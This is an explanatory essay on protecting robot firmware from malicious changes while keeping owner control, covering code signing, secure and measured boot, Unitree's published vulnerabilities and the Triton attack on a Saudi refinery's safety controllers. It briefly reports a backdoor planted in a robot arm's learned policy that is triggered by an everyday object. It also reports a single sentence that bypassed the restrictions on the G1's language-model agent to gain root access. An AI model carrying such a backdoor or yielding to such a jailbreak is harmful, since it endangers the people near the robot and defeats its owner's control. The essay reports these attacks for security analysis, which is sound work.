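# Preventing malicious modification of open-firmware robots while preserving owner control

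## What can be changed in a robot, and who might change it

A robot senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Software controls the movement, and nearly all of that software sits in memory that someone can rewrite. Firmware is the software stored in a device to start it and run its hardware. Manufacturers rewrite firmware to fix faults and add abilities, and attackers rewrite it to take control of the robot. Owners rewrite it to repair a robot, to find out what it is doing, or to keep it working after the manufacturer stops supporting it.

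Open firmware is firmware that the owner can read and replace, whether or not the manufacturer intended it. It is one part of owner control, which is the owner's practical power to inspect, repair, change and restore a machine's software. A malicious modification is a change to that software meant to harm the owner or other people. Any mechanism that lets an owner install new software also lets in anyone who can impersonate the owner, and a mechanism that keeps everybody out keeps the owner out too. Laptops and phones have had this problem for decades, but bad software on a laptop mostly harms data, whereas on a robot it can physically injure people.

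### The layers of a household humanoid

NEO is a humanoid robot for the home. Its maker, 1X, opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) gives its weight as 66 pounds and its maximum lift as more than 150 pounds. It folds laundry, opens the door to guests, holds conversations, and connects over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. Another humanoid, the G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, is a good guide to what is inside such a machine. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of its hardware and software. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which sells security products for robots, and this may influence the paper's language about Trojan horses.

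The lowest level consists of motor controllers, small circuits between the main computer and the joints. A controller receives a command such as "bend this elbow to 40 degrees", reads the joint's position many times a second and sets the current in the motor. It often also holds the limits on force and speed. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), cites a study in which the security company Trend Micro slightly altered such settings in an industrial arm. The arm's movements drifted without triggering an alarm. A tampered low-level chip can also feed false readings to the balance software above it.

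Part of NEO's safety comes from its soft body and light, tendon-driven limbs, which firmware edits cannot change. The repair site iFixit lists the robot's Head Injury Criterion, a number computed from how sharply a blow accelerates the head, as below 250 (lower is better). But the force of a blow depends on the arm's speed, which software sets, so the figure presumably holds only for 1X's software.

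The main computer, which in NEO is built around Nvidia's Jetson Thor chip, runs the operating system and the programs for walking, seeing and talking. In the G1, Mayoral-Vilches mapped 22 such programs, including the movement controller, the voice assistant and the updater, all started and supervised by one master program. Root access, meaning unrestricted control of a computer's operating system, therefore gives control of the legs, the microphones and the update channel. A harmful change at this layer can be simple. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment on a small research humanoid whose balance program ran 1,000 times a second. Delays of microseconds made the program miss its deadlines, and the robot fell over.

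The learned policy can also be changed. This is a trained neural network, stored as a large file of numbers, that turns what a robot senses into movements. 1X promises that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, and a new policy can change a robot's behaviour without any change to its ordinary code. A policy can also contain a hidden backdoor. In one case that Surve and colleagues report, researchers planted one in the model steering a robot arm. The arm worked normally until a particular everyday object came into view, then carried out the behaviour the researchers had planted. Reading the numbers in the file would not have exposed the backdoor.

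The owner gives instructions through a phone app, which in many robots also passes the home Wi-Fi password to the machine. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) describes an app for a robotic arm that sent its commands without encryption, so anyone on the same network could read and forge them. It also describes a test in which injected commands made a four-legged Unitree robot collapse. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports a warning from Spain's cybersecurity agency that a modified app could join a live session with the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, without the real operator noticing.

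The last layer is the manufacturer's cloud service, the servers that hold accounts and send out updates. Through NEO's service, an owner can also book a 1X "Expert" to do a chore the robot has not learned. *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) explains that a 1X employee in a virtual-reality helmet takes over the robot and sees what the robot sees inside the house, and that 1X keeps a recording for training. A change at this layer can reach every robot at once, and it can alter what a robot does without changing its firmware.

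### Who might change it

The most obvious threat is an outsider acting against the owner, and most known flaws can be exploited without touching the robot. Modern Robotics reports that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, assessed 1,134 publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Attackers could use 897 of these over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. The group estimated that 81 of the 255 flaws specific to robots could seriously affect physical safety, but this is not a count of injuries. In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major documented attack on a humanoid, and it was security researchers who carried out the Bluetooth takeover of Unitree robots described in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

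The manufacturer can also act against the owner. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 held open connections to outside servers and sent them audio, images, spatial data and the state of its motors, without notifying users or getting their explicit consent. A robot that does this from the day of sale has not been modified, but a company with an update channel can add such a function later or remove one that the buyer paid for. The G1's updater kept its own standing connection. Privacy promises also depend on the manufacturer's software. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that NEO's owners can mark no-go zones in the home, but 1X writes the software that enforces them.

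The remaining case is an owner who uses the robot against other people, for example by removing a force limit or training it to strike. Unitree sells its R1 humanoid from $4,900. On the product page, Unitree asks buyers to refrain from "any dangerous modifications" and to keep a safe distance, and its terms for its robot dogs forbid unauthorised modification. Neither the request nor the contract term physically prevents modification. These robots can also hurt people without being tampered with, as in the accident described in OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

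### How a device checks its software

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a one-line note or a ten-gigabyte neural network into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given fingerprint, and trying files at random would take roughly 2^256 attempts. An owner who has the right fingerprint can therefore check a file by computing its fingerprint and comparing the two. This check fails if an attacker has also replaced the fingerprint the owner relies on, and someone who can swap a file on a download server can often swap the fingerprint printed beside it.

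Digital signatures address this. The manufacturer generates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the other, the public key. To sign firmware *m*, it computes the fingerprint H(*m*) and combines it with the signing key to produce a signature *s*. The robot holds the public key and runs Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of the signing key signed that exact firmware. An attacker who takes the robot apart and reads out the public key still cannot sign firmware, because that key can only check signatures.

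With a shared key, the sender and receiver hold the same secret. The sender uses it to compute a tag from the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. This is fast and works well between two parties who can both keep the secret. It is dangerous in a mass-produced machine, because any device that can check a message can also forge one. If the manufacturer puts the same key in every unit, a buyer who extracts it from one robot, given enough time, can forge messages to all the others.

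Manufacturers do make this mistake. Among the layers of encryption around the G1's configuration files, Mayoral-Vilches found a key that was identical in every G1 and recovered it in less than 0.02 seconds of computing. Mayoral-Vilches did not break another layer, which was tied to each unit's hardware, and rated the robot's security as probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot. A table in the same work lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the shared key. Key pairs don't provide protection either if the secret key gets out. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* describes a robot app that contained its own secret key, so anyone who downloaded the app could use the key to send the robot commands that appeared to come from the app.

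A single check is not enough, because the program that does the checking is also software, and an attacker who replaces it can skip the check. Designers therefore start from a root of trust, a part of the device that nobody can rewrite and that every later check relies on. It is usually fixed in a chip and typically consists of a very small program and a public key, or the key's fingerprint. When the power comes on, the processor runs this program first. It checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before letting it run. The bootloader checks the operating system before loading it, and the operating system then checks the programs for walking and talking and the file that holds the learned policy before using them.

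A gap early in this chain exposes everything after it, and Mayoral-Vilches lists known weaknesses in the early start-up stages of the G1's main processor. A motor controller with its own processor and memory needs its own chain, or the software controlling the joints goes unchecked. More fundamentally, a signature verifies only the program, not the messages it later receives. If a properly signed program accepts commands from strangers, they can control the robot even when every start-up check succeeds.

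### Stopping a change or recording it

Engineers call a start-up process that refuses software not signed with an accepted key secure boot. Measured boot runs whatever it finds and records a fingerprint of it. Before each component starts, the component before it computes the fingerprint and adds it to a register in a protected chip. Software cannot write to that register directly. It can only extend it:

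new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. A hostile program cannot erase the record of its own loading, because it would have to find an input that returns the value to what it would have been without that program. The owner can compare today's value with last week's. The device can also sign the value and send it to someone else, a procedure called attestation.

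Tamper resistance, such as secure boot, stops a change from being made, while tamper evidence, such as measured boot, lets the change go through but leaves a record or mark of it. A robot's physical parts can be protected in either way. Mayoral-Vilches noted that several critical chips in the G1 had no tamper-evident packaging, so someone who got into the chest could work on the board with less risk of leaving a sign.

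Tamper evidence suits an owner who wants to experiment, since it blocks nothing and still lets a later buyer or an accident investigator find out what happened. In a robot, though, a broken seal may be noticed only after someone has been hurt. Control loops for walking and handling often run faster than once every 10 milliseconds, and Surve and colleagues point out that any safeguard slower than that can only help to explain the accident afterwards. Secure boot acts before the motors turn, but it stops everyone without the right key from running modified firmware, whatever their reasons.

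### Whose lock it is

A signature check lets whoever chooses the accepted keys decide what software the robot runs. A successful check shows that the holder of a particular signing key approved those exact bytes, but not that the software is safe, free of deception, or good for the person who bought the robot. If the root of trust holds only the manufacturer's public key, the robot runs only what the manufacturer approves. If it holds the public half of an owner key, which is a signing key chosen by the owner, the same check gives the owner that control. A robot that accepts both keys will run software approved by either party, even if the software contains mistakes.

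If the lock accepts only the manufacturer's key, an outsider may still break in over the network through a flaw in the approved software, but cannot easily install firmware that survives a restart. An owner who wants to remove a force limit faces the same obstacle, though the owner can still misuse the robot with its approved software. The lock does not stop the manufacturer, and it helps a manufacturer that wants to act against its customers, because a household that discovers an unwelcome function cannot remove it or install something else. It also helps anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key, since every robot in the fleet will accept the thief's firmware as genuine.

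If a robot's firmware is unlocked, the owner can replace the manufacturer's software, but an intruder who gets in once can also keep access permanently. Manufacturers often give buyers more control in the more expensive versions of a product. Every version of Unitree's R1 receives over-the-air updates from the company, but only the EDU version lets the buyer develop software for it.

### The case for locking and the case for owners

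People who want such machines locked can argue that a lock protects bystanders. NEO's buyer agreed to have it in the house, but a visiting child did not. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that attacks on a robot's software can have immediate and irreversible effects. A backup can restore the software but can't undo an injury. An attacker can also target many robots at once. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which also tests a commercial defence product, describes 38 flaws that an AI system found in a lawn-mowing robot. Together, the flaws allowed an override of the robot's safety limits and boundary, and the weakness affected at least 267 machines. A manufacturer can test one version of its software for the risk of injury, but nobody can test everything that ten thousand owners might write. Few people will ever want to reprogram a housekeeping robot, so most buyers would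 not notice a lock, and it protects them and their neighbours from the few who would reprogram one badly.

One reason to let owners modify their robots is that parts wear out. iFixit puts the life of NEO's tendon drive at two million cycles under normal load and 100,000 at three times that load, so parts will need replacing, perhaps long after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the robot. Unitree's warranty on the cheapest R1 lasts six months. Suppliers also fail. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) mentions the bankruptcy of iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Suppliers that stay in business can still be slow to fix flaws. The Robotic Hacking Community could confirm a fix for only 127 of its 255 robot flaws, and when Mayoral-Vilches examined the G1 in 2025, the robot relied on communication software whose support had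 ended in May 2023. An owner who can replace software can fix such problems or pay someone who can. Owners and the researchers they invite can also audit the robot, and it took a researcher with access to the inside of the G1 to show which of its programs were sending data out. The flaws that let strangers into Unitree's robots were in Unitree's own approved firmware, which a manufacturer-only lock would have kept in place until the company chose to replace it.

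## Unitree's robots: the same flaws served owners and attackers

Unitree's robots are cheap enough for researchers to buy with their own money. A writer for Understanding AI paid $4,017, including tariffs and shipping, for a Go2 Pro, one of the company's robot dogs. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that security researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its machines are available and affordable. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly published flaws in the robots, most of which let strangers into other people's machines. Owners have also used some of these flaws to switch on functions in their own robots that Unitree had forbidden or reserved for more expensive versions. A patch that shuts out strangers can shut out these owners too.

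### The Go1's undocumented service

In 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre were tinkering with their own Go1s, an earlier Unitree robot dog, when they found a remote-access service that Unitree had installed without telling buyers. It ran through an outside company's cloud "tunnel", which carries connections from the internet into a machine behind a home router. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found the service's public web interface could, from anywhere, see where Go1s were and, if a dog was online, watch its camera without logging in. If the owner had never changed the factory password, the visitor could also take full control. Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw on each other's dogs and found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been exposed at some point.

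Unitree replied that it had shut the tunnel service down completely, that the Go2 and its humanoids had a more secure version, and that many robots on the market had a similar feature. It blamed hackers who had "illegally obtained the management key" of the service and used it to change data and programs on customers' machines. By this account, one stolen key was enough to change the software in other people's robot dogs. Makris could not tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance channel or had just designed the service badly.

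Shutting down a server protects every Go1 at once without any action from owners, but they have only the company's word that the service is gone. The flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, advised owners to disable the service on the robot itself, which requires access to its operating system.

### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published their next discovery, UniPwn, which affected the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw was in the set-up process, in which the robot receives the home's Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. The robots identified legitimate users by a key that was the same in every unit, then ran part of what those users sent as a command with root access. An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, about 30 metres according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*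 (2026), which relays reporting by Tech Times. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, explains in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that the models shared the flaw because Unitree derived all their firmware from a single codebase.

A hijacked robot could search for others nearby and take them over. Makris also warned that an intruder could plant software that runs when the robot starts and stops it from accepting new firmware, without the user knowing. The owner would then lose both their privacy and the means of restoring the machine. Police in Nottinghamshire, UK, were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris said they had ignored attempts to warn them.

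The researchers first contacted Unitree in May. The company stopped answering in July, the month Makris posted the shared keys on X. On 29 September, nine days after the full disclosure, Unitree wrote that it had finished "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. INCIBE lists the affected firmware as versions up to 1.4.4 on the humanoids and up to 1.1.8 on the dogs, which suggests that later versions fixed the flaw. But a year later, Humanoid Guide repeated Tech Times's finding that independent researchers had documented no public patch and that the weak authentication was still in production firmware. Both accounts could be true if Unitree stopped the robots from running the text as commands but left the shared key in place.

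*The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) describes how the video maker Benn Jordan still managed to run commands on a Unitree dog through the Wi-Fi password field. Posch gives no firmware version, so the dog may have missed an update.

### The 39C3 talk and the Go2 flaws

UniPwn worked only at close range, but in December 2025 Qu, Xu and Xiao presented a takeover that worked over the internet. They presented it in *Skynet Starter Kit* at the Chaos Communication Congress (39C3), a yearly hacker conference in Germany. They had found flaws in the robots' Bluetooth, long-range radio and Wi-Fi connections, and in Unitree's cloud management service. They could also get root access with a single spoken or typed sentence that bypassed the restrictions on the humanoid's AI agent, which is built on a language model. Combining this with the cloud flaw gave them the camera, the speaker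 and complete control. In their published summary, they write in one place that the attack can reach any G1 connected to the internet, and in another that it can reach any Unitree robot. They mention neither a reply from Unitree nor a fix.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a better-documented exchange with the company. Olivier Laflamme and a colleague known as Ruikai split the cost of a Go2, which arrived on 24 October 2025, and found their first flaw two days later. DDS is the messaging system that the robot's programs use to send each other commands. On some firmware versions, one of those programs accepted new code from anyone on the same network without a login. The code ran with root access when somebody pressed a particular button on the handheld controller, and it survived a restart. *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability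 Database (NVD), lists versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9 as affected, along with 1.1.11 in the EDU edition that Unitree sells to developers.

Some machines require physical presence, meaning that someone must touch the machine before its software can change. This does not necessarily stop a remote attacker. On the Go2, someone had to touch the controller, but that person could be the owner, pressing an ordinary button without knowing what it now did.

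The second flaw involved the small programs that owners assemble in Unitree's phone app. Someone who altered the app's stored copy of these programs could run their own code on the robot, on every version from 1.1.7 to 1.1.11. Unitree answered Laflamme within a day, opened a Security Response Center in November, and released version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 to fix the flaw. It also began vetting the scripts that users upload to its marketplace. Laflamme praises the security team, but reports the patch on Unitree's word and doesn't describe testing it. On 24 October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) recorded another critical flaw in the Go2, which nobody was known to have exploited. It affected versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, which are numbered lower than the February update.

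In the ordinary version of 1.1.11, Unitree had already hidden the channel exposed by the first flaw, but Laflamme expects it to stay open in the EDU edition because EDU buyers pay for the ability to send the robot commands from their own programs. The customers with the most control over their robots would then also be the ones whose robots accept commands from anyone on the same network. Owner control doesn't require this. The flaw described in the NVD entry is that the robot never checks who sent a message, and a robot that accepted only messages signed with an owner key would still do everything an EDU buyer wants.

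### Why strangers could alter the update files

On 27 February 2026, a group called Austin Hackers Anonymous submitted an entry to NVD for a more basic flaw, CVE-2026-1442. According to NVD (2026), an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's firmware updates, and the robots would trust the altered files. The flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling at the time.

Unitree had protected the updates by encrypting them. The robot needed the key to read them, and an outsider could recover the key material. Anyone who could decrypt an update could also forge one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) classifies the flaw as the use of a hard-coded cryptographic key. Signing the updates would have protected them much better, because the signing key would never have left Unitree.

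The older Go1 had an even weaker check. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-45467 Detail*, its update process relied only on an unsigned MD5 checksum, so anyone who altered the firmware could compute a new checksum to match.

In the entry for CVE-2026-1442, Austin Hackers Anonymous wrote that there was no publicly documented way to "insert poisoned firmware packages without the equipment owner's knowledge". An altered file does no harm until someone gets it onto a robot, and the owner is best placed to do that. Based on the public evidence as of February 2026, this flaw was therefore more useful to owners who wanted to run their own firmware than to strangers.

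The reassurance, though, covers only already published methods, and it refers only to the owner at the time of installation. A reseller could knowingly install altered firmware and sell the robot to an unsuspecting buyer, and a repair shop could do the same to a customer. Signed updates would prevent this, but if the robot accepted only Unitree's signature, owners could no longer use the hole themselves.

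### UniBLEed

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU and published his findings as UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. He found two routes to root access on the computer that runs the robot's movement. One, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), was open to anyone on the same network, with no login. The other could be started from within Bluetooth range without pairing or a password, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). Both entries cover firmware up to version 1.5.2. Laflamme showed that one hijacked G1 could take over another, but he tested this on only two robots in one room. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws extend to other Unitree models.

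The Bluetooth route is the more instructive one because the encryption protecting each robot's key was sound. A G1 would give its key to any nearby device, but in an encrypted form that only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. When an owner set up the robot, the phone app sent the encrypted key to the cloud and got the usable key back. The cloud service checked that the person asking had a Unitree account, which is free, but not that they owned that robot.

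Unitree added the ownership check in July. After that, The Hacker News reports, owners could still recover the key to their own G1, but the same route no longer worked on other people's robots. No other Unitree repair separates owners from strangers so cleanly. But it leaves Unitree to decide who counts as the owner, so someone who buys a G1 second-hand, or whose account the company closes, would depend on Unitree's server recognizing them as the owner.

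The remaining faults were in the robot's firmware, and accounts of their repair differ because they were written at different times. On 28 August, The Hacker News found no confirmed release that fixed them. On 4 December, Modern Robotics reported Laflamme's later statement that Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme has not checked this himself, and the fix lacks independent confirmation. Reports of his reward also differ. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's August text, which records a payment of $5,000 on 6 August, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth flaw and $1,000 for the other. Modern Robotics gives a total of $6,700. A further payment after August would explain the gap, though neither article mentions one.

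According to Laflamme, an intruder with this access could spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the robot's AI models, or switch off collision detection in a machine that weighs about 90 pounds. Nobody is known to have done any of this to a victim. The security company Rescana announced active exploitation in the title of an alert, but wrote in the text that every known use had been by independent researchers.

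### Unlocking by owners: safety or pricing

Owners were using flaws in Unitree's robots before UniPwn. According to the electronics site Hackaday, an earlier flaw in the Go1 robot dog became the basis of an unofficial set of programming tools that unlocked the dog's expensive features for free. The RoboVerse community works out how Unitree's robots function and maintains a jailbreak, a tool that uses a flaw to give owners root access. At 39C3, Qu and colleagues reported that they had altered the G1's programs and unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on consumer models such as the G1 AIR.

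Whether these limits deserve respect depends on their purpose. The Go1's limit seems to exist so that Unitree can charge more for a programmable version. If a programmable Go1 were too dangerous to sell, it would also be too dangerous at the higher price. Unitree could answer that the buyers who pay more are mostly trained laboratory staff. According to Tech Times, academic and research buyers, together with developers working on their own, accounted for 74% of the humanoids it sold in 2025. But price is a poor test of training, because a hobbyist can have the money and a careful engineer can lack it.

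The G1 AIR is harder to judge. A humanoid that jumps or spins needs clear floor around it, which living rooms often lack, so Unitree could plausibly have a safety reason to forbid some movements only in the consumer version. Qu and colleagues' summary does not list the movements or Unitree's reasons. If Unitree would not unlock them for free for a consumer who showed that they had the space and accepted the risk, the limit is at least partly about pricing.

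Collision detection is plainly a safety limit, since it protects people nearby whatever the buyer paid. But root access defeats all of these limits together. An owner who breaks in to get a feature they consider overpriced can then switch off collision detection too, and so can everyone who downloads the tool that the owner shares. A manufacturer that puts paid features behind the same lock as safety limits gives honest customers a reason to break it. A company that wants its safety limits to last would do better to sell the programming tools openly, or give them away, and enforce limits on force and collisions separately.

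### Hacking a robot to secure it

After UniPwn, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to switch off Bluetooth. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum. His business is a reason for some caution, but the record mostly supports him. An owner can isolate the network from the router without touching the robot's software, but disabling the Go1's tunnel service required changing the robot itself. Makris and Finisterre would not have found that service without probing their own robot dogs.

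Access also matters for settling disputes about what a robot transmits. Unitree rejects Mayoral-Vilches's finding that the G1 sends out data without notifying its users, and says it collects no private data without authorisation. Humanoid Guide knows of no independent audit of the whole platform that settles the question. In July 2026 the US communications regulator added Unitree to its list of companies it considers a national security risk, but the listing doesn't show existing owners what their robots transmit. Owners with root access can check this themselves or hire someone to do it.

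The argument against Mayoral-Vilches is that few owners have the skill to use root access. Most households would benefit more from a prompt patch from Unitree, and a worm could exploit the same flaw left open for skilled owners. It would therefore be hard to defend leaving UniPwn unpatched for the sake of hobbyists.

But patching also takes root access away from owners who have no official way to get it. Laflamme and Ruikai began their work on the Go2 by installing firmware 1.1.7, because the RoboVerse jailbreak worked on that version. An owner who relies on the jailbreak must likewise choose between keeping the old firmware, with its root access and known vulnerabilities, and installing the update, which removes both. Posch gives general distrust of Unitree's firmware updates as another reason to hesitate. The people who understand the robot best therefore have a motive to leave it unpatched,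 on a network where it might infect neighbouring devices.

Unitree could remove that motive by giving owners official access to their robots before it closes the unofficial route. The cloud ownership check of July 2026 was a step in that direction because it shut out strangers but left owners their keys. An owner key stored in the robot would go further because it would still work if Unitree's servers stopped working.

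Some flaws are of no use to owners, so a manufacturer can fix them without reducing owners' control. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use, had an administration page that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open without a login. Modern Robotics reports that an intruder could use the page to steer the robot, watch its cameras and trigger the emergency stop. Requiring a login would take the legitimate operator a few seconds. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. The flaws affect version 5.5.0 of the controller app, and INCIBE's advisory lists no solution so far.

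### Counting robot flaws

Unitree and Ghost Robotics are two manufacturers among many. The Robotic Hacking Community, the DEF CON group whose figures showed that attackers could use most known flaws without touching the robot, opened its database to the public on 2 December 2026. According to Modern Robotics, the group's analysis of data up to 16 November also found that an attacker could use 167 of the 255 robot-specific flaws over a network, with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for about half of the 255, compared with 90% for AI software.

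The gap in confirmed fixes fits what happened at Unitree, where repairs arrived late or without independent checks. It does not mean that half of all robot flaws stay open, because a flaw without a confirmed fix may still have a fix that nobody outside the company has tested, as with firmware 1.5.5.0 for the G1.

The records are also a poor guide to how robots in general compare. They contain only flaws that someone found and published, and researchers tend to study cheap robots. A manufacturer of expensive robots may have a clean record because nobody has looked. Flaws that need physical contact may be scarce in the records because a researcher who can already take over a robot from across the room has little reason to open it up. One attack can also produce several records. UniPwn alone accounts for four CVE entries, according to Hackaday. None of the totals measures how many robots are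 exposed.

The people who assembled the figures also have a commercial interest in the subject. Researchers from a VicOne laboratory organise the group's hacking events, according to its profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, and VicOne helped build the database. The Robot Report describes VicOne as a Tokyo company that helps robot makers and operators find and manage security risks. Others can check the count of flaws against the public entries, so this interest is no reason to doubt it. The group's estimate of how many flaws could seriously affect physical safety calls for more caution because it is the group's own judgement.

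## Industrial controllers: the Triton attack and a key left in the wrong position

Most of Unitree's customers had to exploit a flaw before they could reprogram their robots, but factories can usually reprogram their machines without doing so. Since the late 1960s they have bought programmable controllers, rugged computers that read sensors, apply a set of rules many times a second, and switch valves, pumps and motors. The manufacturer writes the firmware. The plant's engineers write the rules, called logic, and change them whenever the process changes. These controllers are the oldest large-scale example of machines that owners can modify and that can kill people if someone modifies them badly.

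Because of that danger, a refinery or chemical plant normally adds a safety controller, a separate machine that shuts the process down when a limit is passed. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, gives the examples of stopping a rotating machine or cutting off the flow or heating of a gas at a dangerous pressure. In Triconex controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, three processors run the same logic and vote on every output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller drops it. The design favours stopping over carrying on, and the output cards can fall back to a preset safe state even if all three processors fail.

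A safety controller must suit the plant it protects, so the plant's engineers can reprogram it. In 2017 intruders used that ability at a refinery in Saudi Arabia.

### The key at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a refining and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study for the US Department of Energy, describes how intruders got in through a badly configured firewall by May 2017, stole administrators' passwords and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant. Robert Lee, head of the security firm Dragos, put their arrival as early as 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

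From there the intruders ran Triton, software that communicated with the safety controllers using the same protocol as the engineers' programming tool. The protocol required no authentication, according to *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that uses the government's name for Triton. The controllers therefore could not distinguish the intruders from the plant's engineers.

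Each controller has a physical safeguard, a switch that turns with a key. The controller accepts changes to its program when the switch is in the "program" position and rejects them when it is in "run". ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's team for industrial security, confirms that Triton could deliver its payload only with the switch in "program". Dragos found that the switch had been in that position while the plant was operating. E&E News, which investigated the case, reported that the intruders compromised at least six controllers and could overwrite only those that someone had left in program mode.

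According to one line in Idaho National Laboratory's study, the attackers themselves put the key in that position, which would have required an accomplice at the cabinet. Investigators suspected an insider at first, but E&E News reports that the suspicion faded after they traced the attackers' remote route in. Dragos and E&E News both describe switches that were already in the wrong position, which fits the rest of the evidence better.

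The podcast Darknet Diaries attributes the lapse to laziness and explains that the controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room. An engineer who followed the rules would have made two round trips for each change, one to turn the key and one to lock the controller again, which adds up to forty minutes of walking. Leaving the key turned avoided those trips and caused no visible harm on most days. The controllers did raise an alarm when they were in program mode, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, operators dismissed the alarms because their procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day.

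### How the attack came to light

Triton shut the plant down twice, apparently by accident both times. In June it tripped a single controller. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), this happened on a Saturday evening, when a skeleton crew was at work, and the investigation covered the mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. The plant restarted after about a week, and the intruders stayed in its network for two more months.

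At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers started an emergency shutdown. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The controllers' redundant processors had compared their copies of the program and found a mismatch, so the controllers had gone to their safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the mismatch to bugs in Triton. Better-written malware might have stayed hidden until the intruders wanted to use it. The refinery was down for ten days and, by Idaho National Laboratory's estimate, lost about $938,000 in revenue. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, told Dark Reading that the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide.

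Gutmanis blames Schneider Electric for the missed warning in June. Schneider replied that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California, and that cutting their power had erased the memory, so nobody could have found an attack. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant. Whoever is right about June, the weakness Schneider described is real. Triton altered the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory, and CISA confirms that a full reset removes such changes, so unplugging the controller both repaired it and destroyed the evidence.

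Neither secure boot nor measured boot would have caught the change, because the stored firmware that they check at start-up was genuine. The controllers had a check that compared the running firmware with the stored copy to catch later changes, but Triton switched it off.

Iran was the first suspect because a hacking group linked to its government had also probed the refinery's networks. FireEye, the security company that Petro Rabigh had hired, concluded with high confidence in *TRITON Attribution* (2018) that a Russian state research institute, known as TsNIIKhM or CNIIHM, had supported the intrusion. It had no specific evidence that the institute wrote Triton itself. In March 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced the indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, which belongs to Russia's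 defence ministry. Prosecutors allege, though no court has tested the claims, that Gladkikh and others meant the safety system to work unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally", and that they later tried and failed to break into a company that owned similar refineries in the United States.

### What a key switch can and cannot do

The key switch would very probably have blocked the attack if someone had turned it back. Requiring physical presence also helps owners, because it needs no server or account with the manufacturer and would keep working if Schneider went bankrupt. Anyone who holds the key and can reach the cabinet can change the machine, whether or not the manufacturer recognises them as the owner.

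But the switch protects the controller only while it is in the right position. CISA found that an infected controller accepted the attackers' commands wherever the key pointed, so turning it to "run" after the infection would not have blocked them until the next full reset. This suggests that the firmware enforced the switch's position, and that altered firmware could stop doing so. A switch wired to cut the programming connection would still work after an attacker had changed the firmware.

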